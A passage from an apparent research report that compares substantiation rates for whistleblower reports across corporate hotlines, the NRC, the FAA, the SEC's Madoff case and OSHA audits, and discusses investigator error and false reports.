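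The rates for single types can also change abruptly. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61% to 46% in one year. These reports number in the tens of thousands, so chance is an unlikely cause. The mix of reports may have changed, or the way a few large companies classify them. More than half of all reports are in catch-all categories such as "other human resources", which limits what the breakdown by type can show.

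### Named and anonymous reporters, employees and outsiders

The median organization substantiates 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones, and the gap has been about this size since 2022. Anonymous reporters may be less careful or less honest, but they are also harder to question. At the median organization, only 31% return to the reporting system after filing, so investigators often cannot ask for a missing date or document. Anonymous reports are also more common for subjects such as harassment, where substantiation rates are low for named reports too.

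Companies substantiate 39% of web reports and 33% of phone reports, even though more of the web reports are anonymous (71% against 50%), so anonymity cannot explain every difference in the rates. The highest rate, 60%, is for reports that arrive by other routes, mostly in person. Almost all of those reporters give their names, and a manager may have judged some of the reports credible before logging them.

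Germany's reporting office could compare employees with outsiders only by what they alleged, but NAVEX has confirmation rates for both groups. The median is about 43% for employees and 33% for third parties such as customers and suppliers. Third parties are less often anonymous than employees, and more of their reports concern business integrity, which has a higher confirmation rate than workplace conduct. Both differences should raise third parties' confirmation rate, so their lower rate is fair evidence that inside access helps people make reports that investigators can confirm. It doesn't show that outsiders are wrong more often, because a customer may correctly notice a problem without knowing enough for the company to trace it.

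### Retaliation reports

Organizations substantiate retaliation reports less often than any other type, and the rate differs by region. In 2024, organizations with headquarters in North America substantiated 17% of retaliation reports, compared with 28% in the Asia-Pacific region and 32% in Europe, according to NAVEX (2025). For reports of all types, the regional rates ranged only from 45% to 48%.

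The EU directive's presumption of retaliation may make European companies more willing to accept a claim. European claims may also be stronger, and NAVEX's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. North American organizations supply about 93% of the reports, so the worldwide rate of 16% in 2025 mostly reflects North American organizations.

A company that confirms retaliation admits that it may have broken the law, so some of these rates are probably too low. But OSHA has no such stake and also makes few formal findings in workers' favor, so the difficulty of proving a motive must account for some of the gap. As with OSHA's cases, these rates do not show how many of the original disclosures were correct.

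### First-hand and second-hand knowledge

Two business professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, compared reports from people who saw wrongdoing with reports from people who heard about it, a distinction NAVEX's benchmark does not make. NAVEX gave them access to data on more than 2 million reports to over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. Companies were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), although the professors had expected the opposite. That is a relative difference, so if companies substantiated 30% of first-hand reports, the second-hand rate would be about 44%.

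Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes a larger gap, with second-hand reports from the same period nearly twice as likely to be substantiated as firsthand ones.

The researchers' article for CFO, an outlet for finance executives, uses "second-hand" broadly to include people who were told about misconduct, overheard it, or came across a document or file by accident. An employee who happens to find a falsified invoice counts as a second-hand reporter, even though the invoice may be better evidence than an eyewitness's memory.

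Stubben and Welch suggest two reasons for the result. Many first-hand reports are about minor personal disputes, which people seldom bother to report when the dispute is someone else's. Some people with direct knowledge also took part in the wrongdoing, so they stay silent for fear of punishment.

In a passage reproduced in Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019), the researchers note that first-hand reports more often concern harassment and discrimination, while second-hand reports more often concern accounting and business integrity. Adjusting for these categories cannot remove every difference in how easy the claims are to check.

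The gap may also come partly from how investigators judge reports. In experiments by Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), reported in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assumed that people pass on a second-hand concern only if it is legitimate. If company investigators think the same way, they will reject some accurate first-hand reports and accept some false second-hand ones. The hotline data are good evidence that a company should not dismiss a report for being second-hand, but weaker evidence that second-hand reports are more often true.

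Another finding may have the same cause. Welch and Penman (2021), in *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data*, state that companies more often substantiate reports containing less information. First-hand reports tend to be more detailed, so this could be largely the same pattern measured in another way. (Carrie Penman is an executive at NAVEX.)

There is no comparable evidence on whether several people reporting the same problem are right more often than one person. ASIC asked companies only for totals, and neither NAVEX's benchmark nor the published findings of Stubben and Welch give rates by number of reporters, so the value of independent confirmation has to be estimated another way.

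### Do more reports mean more wrongdoing?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used nearly 2 million of the NAVEX reports to test whether internal reporting predicts later trouble. They could see each report's category, some details about the reporter and the outcome of the company's review, but not names or the text of the reports. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, even though Congress had required public companies to set up these channels for accounting complaints.

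They then matched each company's use of its system with later lawsuits and government fines, using regressions to control for other company traits. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller fines, and fewer and less costly major lawsuits. This suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly reflect the amount of wrongdoing, because companies with more wrongdoing should have faced more legal trouble.

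*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the paper, compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the internal reporting system. That is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses the system more than five in six others do. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

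Stubben and Welch interpret the results as showing that reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. Good management could also produce both results, by encouraging employees to speak up and by preventing violations. Companies that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. The regressions can adjust for these measured traits, but not for everything that makes a company well run. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company, but weaker evidence that the reports themselves prevented lawsuits.

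### A low rate: bad reports or an open channel?

A company's substantiation rate can fall because its reports have become less accurate, or because people have started to report problems they would once have kept to themselves. Welch and Penman found that calling the system a "help line" brings in more reports and lowers the share that companies substantiate.

Suppose a company receives 100 reports and substantiates 45. It renames its hotline, and the next year it receives 200 and substantiates 70. The substantiation rate has dropped from 45% to 35%, but the company has confirmed 25 more problems. If it had substantiated only 45 of the 200, the extra reports would have added work but no confirmed problems. The substantiation rate falls in both cases, but the number of confirmed reports per 100 employees rises only in the first.

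A company can also avoid a low substantiation rate by receiving no reports. In ASIC's survey, 30 of the 134 companies had received no disclosures in the year, including six with more than 2,500 employees. Some may have had little to report, but at others, staff may not have known about the channel or trusted it.

But openness is not the main reason that substantiation rates differ. In NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), North American organizations had a median of 1.86 reports per 100 employees in 2025 and European ones had 0.77, yet the median substantiation rates in all regions were between 41% and 45%. The Australian companies had few disclosures (a median of 0.22 per 100 employees) and a low substantiation rate. ASIC warns that its figures are not directly comparable with NAVEX's, but stricter definitions, weaker investigations or less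 accurate reports are more likely to explain that combination than an unusually open channel.

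## Safety concerns raised in nuclear power and aviation

When a company investigates a hotline report, it is judging its own conduct. Workers in nuclear power and aviation can also take a safety concern to a government regulator, which has its own technical staff who must decide whether the concern is justified. These concerns resemble an engineer's warning about an AI model more than most fraud reports do.

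The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors and many users of radioactive material, substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about materials between 2020 and 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found violations in about 9% of the safety complaints it received over a similar period, but in 41% of the fiscal 2022 cases where it had reached a finding.

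These percentages are all imperfect measures of workers' technical judgment, because the NRC's figures include retaliation claims and the FAA asks whether someone broke a rule, a narrower question than whether something is dangerous.

### How the NRC evaluates an allegation

The NRC defines an "allegation" as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in the activities it regulates. An allegation typically contains one to three concerns, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, and the agency calculates its substantiation rates from individual concerns.

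A technician might report that a crew skipped a valve inspection, that a supervisor deliberately signed for it anyway, and that the plant demoted the technician for objecting. This would be one allegation with three concerns. Inspectors can check the valve and its records, while the NRC's Office of Investigations looks into the signature. The NRC calls the retaliation claim discrimination and may offer mediation before investigating it.

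If an allegation raises three concerns and the NRC confirms only one, such as a skipped inspection, the NRC's rate for that allegation is one in three. OSC would count the same disclosure as substantiated "in whole or part", for a rate of 100%. This difference in counting may explain part of the gap between the NRC's 22% and OSC's 66%.

The NRC can also send a concern to the plant's operator and ask for a response, so some of the evidence may come from the company the worker accused. Thirty-nine states regulate certain radioactive materials themselves, so the NRC refers people with concerns about those materials to the states and leaves the concerns out of its own totals. Thirteen of these states received 182 allegations in one year, compared with 261 for the NRC in 2024.

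### What the 22% and 47% include

The yearly rate for reactor concerns ranged from 18% to 26% over the five years. It fell from 26% in 2023 to 18% in 2024. The rate for materials concerns fell from 56% to 39% between the same two years, though some of the 2024 concerns were still open.

The rate is probably higher for materials because the concerns are easier to check. Companies that need a materials license include fuel plants, hospitals and sellers of smoke detectors or glowing gunsights. In several recent years, many concerns came from consumers who had noticed radioactive products for sale online. An inspector can check such a concern by finding the listing and looking up the seller's license. Many reactor concerns depend on a manager's motives, as retaliation reports to company hotlines do, and motives are harder to establish.

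Discrimination claims were the largest category of reactor concerns in 2024. Of these claims, 41% met the NRC's initial test, which requires facts suggesting that the employer punished the worker at least partly for raising a concern. By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 claims, but it had closed only about a quarter of those that met the test. In 83% of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn.

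The annual report gives no separate rate for technical concerns, but that rate is likely to be higher than 22%. If a quarter of all reactor concerns were about discrimination and the NRC substantiated none of them, the rate for the rest would be about 29%.

Reports from companies and NRC staff, however, probably raise the overall rate. The NRC does not normally count a problem as an allegation when a company's managers report it officially, but it does count suspected willful violations. Companies supplied 48% of all such concerns in 2024, often after starting an internal investigation. NRC inspectors who suspect a willful violation can also have it recorded as an allegation. Both groups have usually seen some evidence before they file, so their concerns are probably confirmed more often than those of a worker acting alone.

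### Reactor allegations since 2022

The NRC also publishes running totals for each plant, excluding allegations from its own staff. Between January 2022 and June 2026 it received 737 allegations about reactor sites, according to the plant totals in its *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. About 80 were still under evaluation, based on its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

In about 130 (20%) of the roughly 660 closed allegations, the NRC both substantiated the allegation and took regulatory action, such as citing a violation or issuing an order. The 130 is the sum of the plant totals in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*. This 20% is close to the 22% rate for individual concerns, even though it excludes allegations from NRC staff and requires regulatory action. But it counts whole allegations, which can contain several concerns and so have more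 than one chance to be substantiated, and it still includes reports that companies made about themselves.

The 20% is also a lower limit on the share of allegations substantiated. The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* lists "Allegations Substantiated" separately from those with a regulatory response, so the agency can substantiate an allegation without taking any action.

Several allegations can concern the same problem. The River Bend plant in Louisiana was the subject of 10 allegations in 2023, and the NRC substantiated 8 of them with a regulatory response. One regulatory action can cover several allegations, so the 8 might concern separate problems or a single problem that eight people reported. If they concern a single problem, they would be weak evidence of how often a person who reports alone is right.

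#### A chilled workplace at Saint Lucie

Allegations from people working at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Ten of the concerns in these allegations were about a "chilling effect", meaning workers felt discouraged from raising safety problems, and six were about discrimination.

During an inspection that ended in June 2024, NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from the engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection departments. They concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. A separate evaluation covered the operations department, where most of the concerns had arisen. After about 75 interviews, the evaluation team found that most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns with their managers because of senior management's behavior.

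The NRC substantiated the allegation about operations. If it had relied on the 12 interviews from the other departments, it could easily have rejected an accurate claim.

The workers were right that people in operations were afraid to speak up, but the NRC did not substantiate any of the six discrimination concerns, which alleged that the plant had punished particular people for doing so. A third of the workers who had raised those concerns chose not to pursue them.

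### Aviation complaints at two agencies

AIR21, a law passed in 2000, prohibits airlines and aircraft manufacturers from retaliating against workers who report safety problems (Schweller, 2025, *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*). When a worker files a complaint under the law, OSHA decides whether the employer retaliated, and the FAA examines the safety problem.

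The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation receives the safety complaints and decides which ones to investigate. It usually sends complaints about airlines to the FAA's Flight Standards Service and those about manufacturers to its Aircraft Certification Service, then oversees the investigations. Both divisions regulate the companies they investigate, so a confirmed complaint may also reveal a failure in their own oversight.

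The office received 154 safety complaints in fiscal 2022, according to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023). It referred 70 for investigation and sent 35 to the FAA's safety hotline. It judged that the other 49 needed no further investigation because they described no violation, duplicated another complaint or concerned a matter the FAA had already investigated.

By the time of the report, the FAA had found a violation in 15 of the 70 investigated cases and no violation in 22. It was handling one through an airline program for voluntarily disclosing problems, and the other 32 were unfinished. The table compares these results with OSHA's decisions on AIR21 retaliation complaints in fiscal 2023.

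| Measure | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FAA violation findings, of all complaints received | 15 of 154 | 10% |
| FAA violation findings, of complaints referred for investigation | 15 of 70 | 21% |
| FAA violation findings, of cases with a finding | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| OSHA positive outcomes for the worker, of AIR21 cases closed | 11 of 66 | 17% |

The 41% could change a great deal as the FAA finishes its work. Its list runs roughly in order of arrival, and none of the last 16 cases had a result. The FAA would have found violations in 67% of the investigated cases if all 32 unfinished cases ended with a violation finding, and in 21% if none did.

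OSHA's 17% can't be used to check the FAA's figures, because OSHA decides whether the employer retaliated and the FAA decides whether there was a safety violation. More than half of the FAA's 70 case summaries mention a firing, suspension or other penalty for the worker. The FAA had reached a finding in 25 of these cases, and it found a violation in only 7. As in other retaliation cases, OSHA could still rule for or against any of these 25 workers, whatever the FAA found.

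#### Results by type of worker

The FAA's case list includes each person's occupation, so it is possible to compare groups, although the numbers are very small.

| Who complained | Violation | No violation | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| FAA employees | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Manufacturing workers | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cabin crew | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mechanics and technicians | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Others | 0 | 5 | 5 |

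(The table leaves out the voluntary-disclosure case. One FAA employee's case appears under "violation" because the FAA's total of 15 is otherwise one short, although its summary mentions only recommendations.)

The FAA found violations in all five cases brought by its own employees, but four of the five have essentially the same description, that FAA officials overlooked serious safety shortcomings at a passenger airline. These four also have file numbers in the format OSC uses for disclosures, so they had probably passed OSC's screening before the FAA investigated. If the four count as one case, the FAA found violations in 12 of 34 cases with a finding, or 35%.

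Pilots' complaints were substantiated at a higher rate than manufacturing workers', but with only 14 and 6 findings the gap could be due to chance. It may also be easier for a pilot to show that a flight broke a specific rule than for a factory worker to show that a production process was faulty. Different FAA divisions handled most of the two groups' complaints, so one division may have been harder to convince.

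### The Seattle Times analysis

In 2024, after part of a Boeing aircraft blew out in flight, The Seattle Times examined the FAA's reports to Congress for 2020 through 2023. Malone's *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers* counted 728 safety complaints. About 8.5% of them (roughly 62) led to violation findings, and the FAA dismissed nearly 40% before the fact-finding stage.

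The article also states that more than 90% of the complaints ended without the FAA finding a violation. In fiscal 2022, the FAA found "no violation" in only 22 of 154 complaints, or 14%. Most of the others were screened out, sent to the hotline or left unfinished, so the 90% figure does not mean that the FAA investigated and rejected nine out of ten complaints. Malone notes that it is impossible to know how many of the dismissed complaints lacked merit.

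FAA spokesperson Ian Gregor told the newspaper that the agency discards complaints that lack enough information and those that don't qualify as whistleblower claims because, in the FAA's view, the worker's job was not at risk. A complaint discarded for the second reason could still describe a real safety problem.

Walsh reports in *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints* that the FAA disputed parts of the newspaper's article and said it investigates more complaints than the article claimed. Some of the disagreement may come from complaints that the whistleblower office sends to the hotline. These may still be investigated, but the office's totals do not include the results. In fiscal 2022 the hotline made more than 5,500 referrals for investigation or other action, covering matters raised by the public as well as by workers.

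The two sides also disagree about the program's independence. Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, objected that the FAA administrator has the final say over investigations and that rulings pass through the agency's legal office. Gregor replied that the law forbids the administrator from blocking an investigation and that the program has been separate from the chief counsel's office since 2012.

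The five findings in favor of FAA employees are modest evidence that the office will confirm complaints about the FAA itself. They are not conclusive, because the same office investigated the disputed disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel about pilots' medical certificates.

Distrust of the FAA also affects which complaints it receives. Devine tells whistleblowers to avoid its program. Santiago Paredes, a former quality inspector at Spirit AeroSystems, which builds fuselages for Boeing's 737 MAX, instead took his concerns to federal investigators as a witness in a shareholder lawsuit. If people with lawyers and good evidence tend to go elsewhere, the FAA's 8.5% rate will understate how often aviation workers are right.

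### When "no violation" leaves a real hazard

An FAA finding of "no violation" means investigators did not establish a breach of a regulation, order or standard. A hazard may fall outside all of these. If a maintenance procedure meets every requirement but leads tired mechanics to install a part backward, a mechanic who reports the procedure is right about the danger even though nobody has broken a rule.

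Sometimes the worker may have prevented the violation. In one fiscal 2022 case, a pilot reported being forced to resign for refusing to fly below the permitted minimums. In another, a mechanic reported being fired for insisting on following the manual when replacing a pin in an aircraft's tail. The FAA found no violation in either case and did not explain why in its summaries. But if the pilot never made the flight and the mechanic did the job correctly, there may have been no violation to find, even if the pressure to cut corners was real.

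Evidence can also disappear before investigators arrive. A manufacturing technician reported being fired for using a faulty gauge that a senior manager had supplied, and again the FAA found no violation. In such a case, the company could replace the gauge before an inspector tested it, and the old records might then show only that the technician had taken bad measurements.

Malone found that the FAA had closed investigations into problems similar to those suspected in the January 2024 blowout, when a door-sized panel fell off a 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. These problems included missing documentation and unqualified workers doing safety-critical jobs. The similarity is a reason not to treat a closed case as proof that a type of hazard is absent, but it does not show that the earlier complaints were right, because they may have involved different work or different aircraft.

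A company can reject a safety claim and still find it useful. Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Boeing, alleged that its factory in Renton, Washington, was losing track of substandard parts, which might have ended up in aircraft. After two internal investigations, Boeing said that none of his concerns affected safety and that it had found no evidence that defective parts had been installed, but it called his disclosure useful. His complaint to the FAA was still pending when the newspaper published its analysis.

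A violation finding can also be misleading, because some violations are minor and investigators may find one that the worker never mentioned. One pilot reported being fired after complaining that a captain had brought a large knife on a flight, and the FAA found a violation. The summary omits which rule the airline or captain broke and whether passengers were in danger.

### Expert dissent inside the NRC

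The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure, called the differing professional opinion, for its own experts who believe the agency has made a mistake. The procedure is a useful comparison because the dissenter often has much the same technical information as the colleagues who disagree.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinion program lets employees and contractors challenge an established NRC position on a technical, legal or policy question (NRC, 2023). A separate non-concurrence procedure applies while a document is still in draft. Staff are expected to discuss a disagreement with their supervisors first, and most disputes end there.

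If the dispute continues, the employee files a written opinion, and the NRC normally appoints a panel of people who know the subject. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel has at least three members, and the dissenter can nominate one of them. The panel reports its conclusions to a senior manager, who decides. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

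#### How often dissenters change the outcome

The NRC has not published a success rate for these opinions, but its reviews contain partial evidence. A panel of senior managers and a union representative examined all 47 cases filed after the previous review in 1994 to find people who deserved recognition for an important contribution (NRC, 2002). The panel picked 16 cases, then dropped 3 as not significant enough. Six of the remaining 13 dissenters had already received recognition. The panel recommended awards for two others, whose dissents had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for five.

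At least 2 of the 47 dissents (4%) therefore changed a decision, and managers considered the contributions of 13 (28%) worth recognizing. The true share that changed a decision could be well above 4%, because the panel was choosing people for awards rather than trying to count every changed decision, and it did not report whether the other 11 recognized dissents had changed one.

A dissent can lead to improvements even if the panel rejects its main argument. The NRC revised the procedure in 2004, and by the end of 2005 it had accepted nine opinions and closed two, both of which led to improvements in its procedures (NRC, 2006). One concerned how the agency evaluates mock attacks on nuclear plants. The other questioned whether staff had properly reviewed the restraints that stop a broken pipe from thrashing at the Oconee plant. The panel concluded that the review had been appropriate, but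 it still recommended that inspectors return to the issue. The Oconee case would therefore qualify as a useful dissent, even though a strict count would record the dissenter as wrong.

Dissenters' assessments of the process are fairly positive. Staff filed 28 opinions between 2004 and 2014, and the agency issued 24 decisions, according to NRC (2014). The agency surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the final decision. Those decisions did not necessarily change as a result, and the survey left out dissenters who had quit, who may have been less satisfied.

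In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) reviewed both of the NRC's dissent procedures. He collected more than 400 criticisms and tried to check them against the agency's tracking systems, but those had relevant data only about delays. Many of the people he interviewed agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard.

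Even a success rate that covered every formal case would probably underestimate how often the NRC's experts are right to disagree. If an engineer points out a clear mistake in a calculation, a supervisor can correct it the same day, and no one files a formal opinion. Formal cases are those in which the dissenter failed to persuade colleagues informally. Harrison notes that the NRC cannot measure how many disagreements staff resolve in their everyday work.

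Some people with good objections may never file. In the staff survey the NRC cited in 2014, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. On a separate question, 18% said using it could harm their careers and 46% were unsure. Those who do file may be unusually confident or unusually secure in their jobs, and it is unclear whether that makes them right more often.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21 (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Staff now rank each dissent by safety importance and give more resources to the more serious ones. They also check whether the agency has already addressed the issue. Those assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the changes would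 not make reviews less thorough.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles about ten or fewer formal dissents of both kinds a year, so slow reviews affect only a small part of its work. In two trials of the new non-concurrence procedure, staff finished in an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. The trials show that the NRC can decide faster, but two cases are too few to show whether it still recognizes a correct dissent. The ranking is especially risky for unfamiliar hazards because staff must judge how serious a problem is before anyone has studied it in depth.

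## Wrong findings by investigators and knowingly false reports

When investigators reject a report, either the reporter or the investigators may be wrong. A regulator that substantiates 40 of 100 claims has a substantiation rate of 40% whether 40 claims were true and it confirmed them all, or 80 were true and it confirmed only half.

Two numbers describe an investigator's accuracy. The detection rate, *s*, is the chance that an investigation substantiates a true claim, and the false-finding rate, *f*, is the chance that it substantiates a false one. The formula for estimating how often disclosers are wrong uses both, but no program publishes either, because measuring them would require an independent way of knowing the truth. The evidence suggests a detection rate of roughly 50% to 90% and a false-finding rate of roughly 2% to 20%, but both ranges depend heavily on judgement.

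### True claims that investigators missed

The best-documented investigative failure is the SEC's handling of Bernard Madoff. He confessed in December 2008 to running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, had tried for several years to warn the agency. He sent versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

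After an eight-month investigation into the SEC's handling of Madoff, the agency's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about him between 1992 and 2008, one of which was a set of internal e-mails that SEC examiners came across at another firm (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). SEC staff conducted two investigations and three examinations but never checked with an independent third party whether Madoff was really trading.

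The staff who investigated the 2005 complaint doubted it almost from the start. They spent most of their effort on side issues, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and turned down offers of more evidence. They asked a securities industry body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. It told them he held none, which contradicted his account of his strategy, but they did not follow up. Kotz concluded that doing so would have uncovered the fraud.

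The failed investigations also misled investors. Madoff told hesitant clients that the SEC had examined his firm, and some found this reassuring because they mistook an unproven allegation for a disproved one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have missed a true claim more recently. One of its medical officers told the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) that short staffing had delayed reviews of medical certificates that outside examiners had issued to pilots. The officer alleged that about 1,200 people held certificates they might not have qualified for. According to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*, FAA doctors had to review fewer than 600 of the certificates issued in 2023 and failed to resolve 479 cases within the 60-day limit.

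The FAA called the allegations unsubstantiated, though it increased its number of medical officers from 52 to 78. OSC wrote to the president in May 2026 that the FAA's conclusions about the lack of safety risks did not appear reasonable. The agencies seem to agree that the delays happened but disagree about whether they were dangerous. OSC did not reinvestigate, so its letter is good evidence that the FAA's finding was poor but does not prove that anyone flew while unfit.

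These cases show that investigators miss true claims, but not how often. The truth about Madoff came out because he confessed. When a fraud stays hidden, the people who reported it still appear to have been wrong, so the known misses are only part of the total. The known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and inspectors general look for failures and rarely write about false tips that staff correctly closed. The Madoff case would look the same whether the SEC had missed 5% or 80% of its true tips. The six complaints all concerned one fraud, so they can't be counted as six separate tests.

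Measuring the rate would require reinvestigating a random sample of closed claims more thoroughly. No whistleblower program appears to have published such a study. OSC's ratings of agency reports come closest, but the ten 2019 cases from inewsource's database are too few to give a rate.

### Audits of OSHA's investigators

The Labor Department's inspector general sampled retaliation complaints handled by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The auditors checked whether investigators had taken the steps OSHA's manual requires, but not whether their findings were correct.

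| Audit | Complaints covered | Sampled cases that missed at least one essential step |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Three main laws, year to October 2009 | 116 of 148 (78%) |
| 2015 | Nationwide, October 2012–March 2014 | 24 of 132 (18%) |
| 2020 | One western region, October 2010–September 2018 | 96% |

*Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, estimated that 80% of applicable investigations had missed at least one step (range 72% to 87%). In 23% of cases, there was no sign of a formal interview with the worker. In 37%, investigators had not tried to interview all the relevant witnesses the worker named, and in 38% there was no evidence that the worker had a fair chance to answer the employer's defense. These omissions mostly hurt the worker's side, so they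 are more likely to have led investigators to reject true claims than to uphold false ones.

The improvement to 18% reported in *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2015) is probably real but smaller than it looks. The auditors used a different list of steps, which no longer included face-to-face interviews, and many steps did not apply to complaints that OSHA had closed early. Investigators were required to identify and contact witnesses in only 33 of the 132 complaints, and they failed to do so in 7 of those 33 (21%). The auditors also found that OSHA had been slow to tell its own safety inspectors and other agencies about alleged violations, so a true report of a hazard could go unexamined while OSHA handled the retaliation complaint.

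The third audit began when an investigator in OSHA's Region IX, which includes California, alleged that the office's handling of complaints had broken down and left workers unprotected. *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020), by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found no violation of law and no gross mismanagement. It did find that 96% of the sampled cases were incomplete and that 88% had missed the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. A strict count would record this whistleblower's disclosure as unsubstantiated, although much of what the investigator described was true. The 96% applies only to this region, which had about twice the usual caseload and which the auditors examined because of these allegations.

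These percentages don't measure how often investigators were wrong, because an investigator can skip the closing interview and still reach the right decision. The audits are good evidence that OSHA often rejected complaints without investigating enough to know whether they were true, so its detection rate for retaliation complaints in those years was probably not high. They are only indirect evidence of how well other agencies investigate disclosures.

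### False claims that succeed

There is less evidence about false claims that investigators uphold. Settlements are the most likely place to find them, because an employer may pay to end a claim it could have defeated. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program*, an audit for Congress, covers the retaliation complaints that OSHA closed in fiscal 2007. Among these, payments under the Occupational Safety and Health Act averaged $5,288, and the smallest was $65.

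Fighting a case could easily cost more than that, so some employers presumably paid workers whose claims they believed were false. But those workers could not sue on their own, and one with a strong claim might also have accepted a small sum. Settlements under Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law, averaged $133,575. Few employers would pay that much just to avoid paperwork, though a long federal lawsuit can cost more. The size of a settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether the claim was true.

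Some recorded successes were clerical errors. GAO checked the paperwork for 371 complaints that OSHA had listed as settled. Workers had withdrawn 18 of them and OSHA had dismissed 5, so at least 6% were not settlements. The outcome of another 25 was unclear.

Reversals on appeal are also a poor measure of false findings. The Labor Department's review board decided 50 retaliation cases that year. It reversed four rulings in favor of workers and reduced the payment in one other. The four reversals are 8% of all 50 cases, but calculating a reversal rate would require the number of rulings for workers that the board reviewed, which GAO does not give. The board often reversed because the evidence did not show that the law protected the worker or that the employer had punished them. A worker can lose on appeal, as Trevor Murray did in his case against UBS, without anyone deciding that the original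 disclosure was false.

Appeals can also expose mistakes that hurt workers. Of 207 cases that reached the department's administrative law judges, 71 (34%) ended in a settlement or a ruling for the worker. That share doesn't measure how often OSHA was wrong, because employers can appeal too, and workers with strong cases are probably more likely to continue. A separate OSHA committee denied 68 of the 69 appeals it handled, and the worker withdrew the other. But the committee could only accept a dismissal or send the case back to the office that had dismissed it, so its record is not strong evidence that the dismissals were correct.

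### Lies, exaggerations and honest mistakes

Suppose a nurse reports that a hospital billed for 50 scans it never performed. If another clinic performed all 50 and she had no way of knowing, she made an honest mistake. If she knew of only five missing scans and reported 50, she exaggerated. If she knew the hospital had performed every scan and wanted to hurt a manager, she lied.

An agency that counts claims confirmed "in whole or part" would list the exaggerated report as substantiated. It would list both the mistake and the lie as unsubstantiated, because proving a lie takes evidence of what the nurse knew, and investigators who have found no violation have little reason to look for it. Official figures therefore contain almost no information about lying. The German reporting staff's view that plainly malicious reports are very rare is only an impression, and the number of SEC bans for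 frivolous award claims is not a count of false tips.

#### An experiment on false reports

Researchers can measure lying directly in a laboratory, where they know the truth. For *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, to play 30 rounds of a game for money.

In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer extra money and harmed a third player. Before learning what the employer had done, the employee decided whether to report if there was misconduct and whether to report if there was none. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then fire the employee, unless the rules of that version protected the employee. Employers earned more by replacing low-productivity employees,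 so those employees had the most to gain from protection.

The table shows the four main versions. In cells with two percentages, the first is for low-productivity employees and the second is for high-productivity employees.

| When the employee was protected | Reported when there was no misconduct | Reported when there was misconduct | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% / 14% | 76% / 64% | 93% |
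| After any report | 81% / 38% | 97% / 89% | 65% |
| After a report that led to an investigation | 72% / 27% | 90% / 81% | 79% |
| Only after an investigation confirmed misconduct | 19% / 5% | 92% / 80% | 79% |

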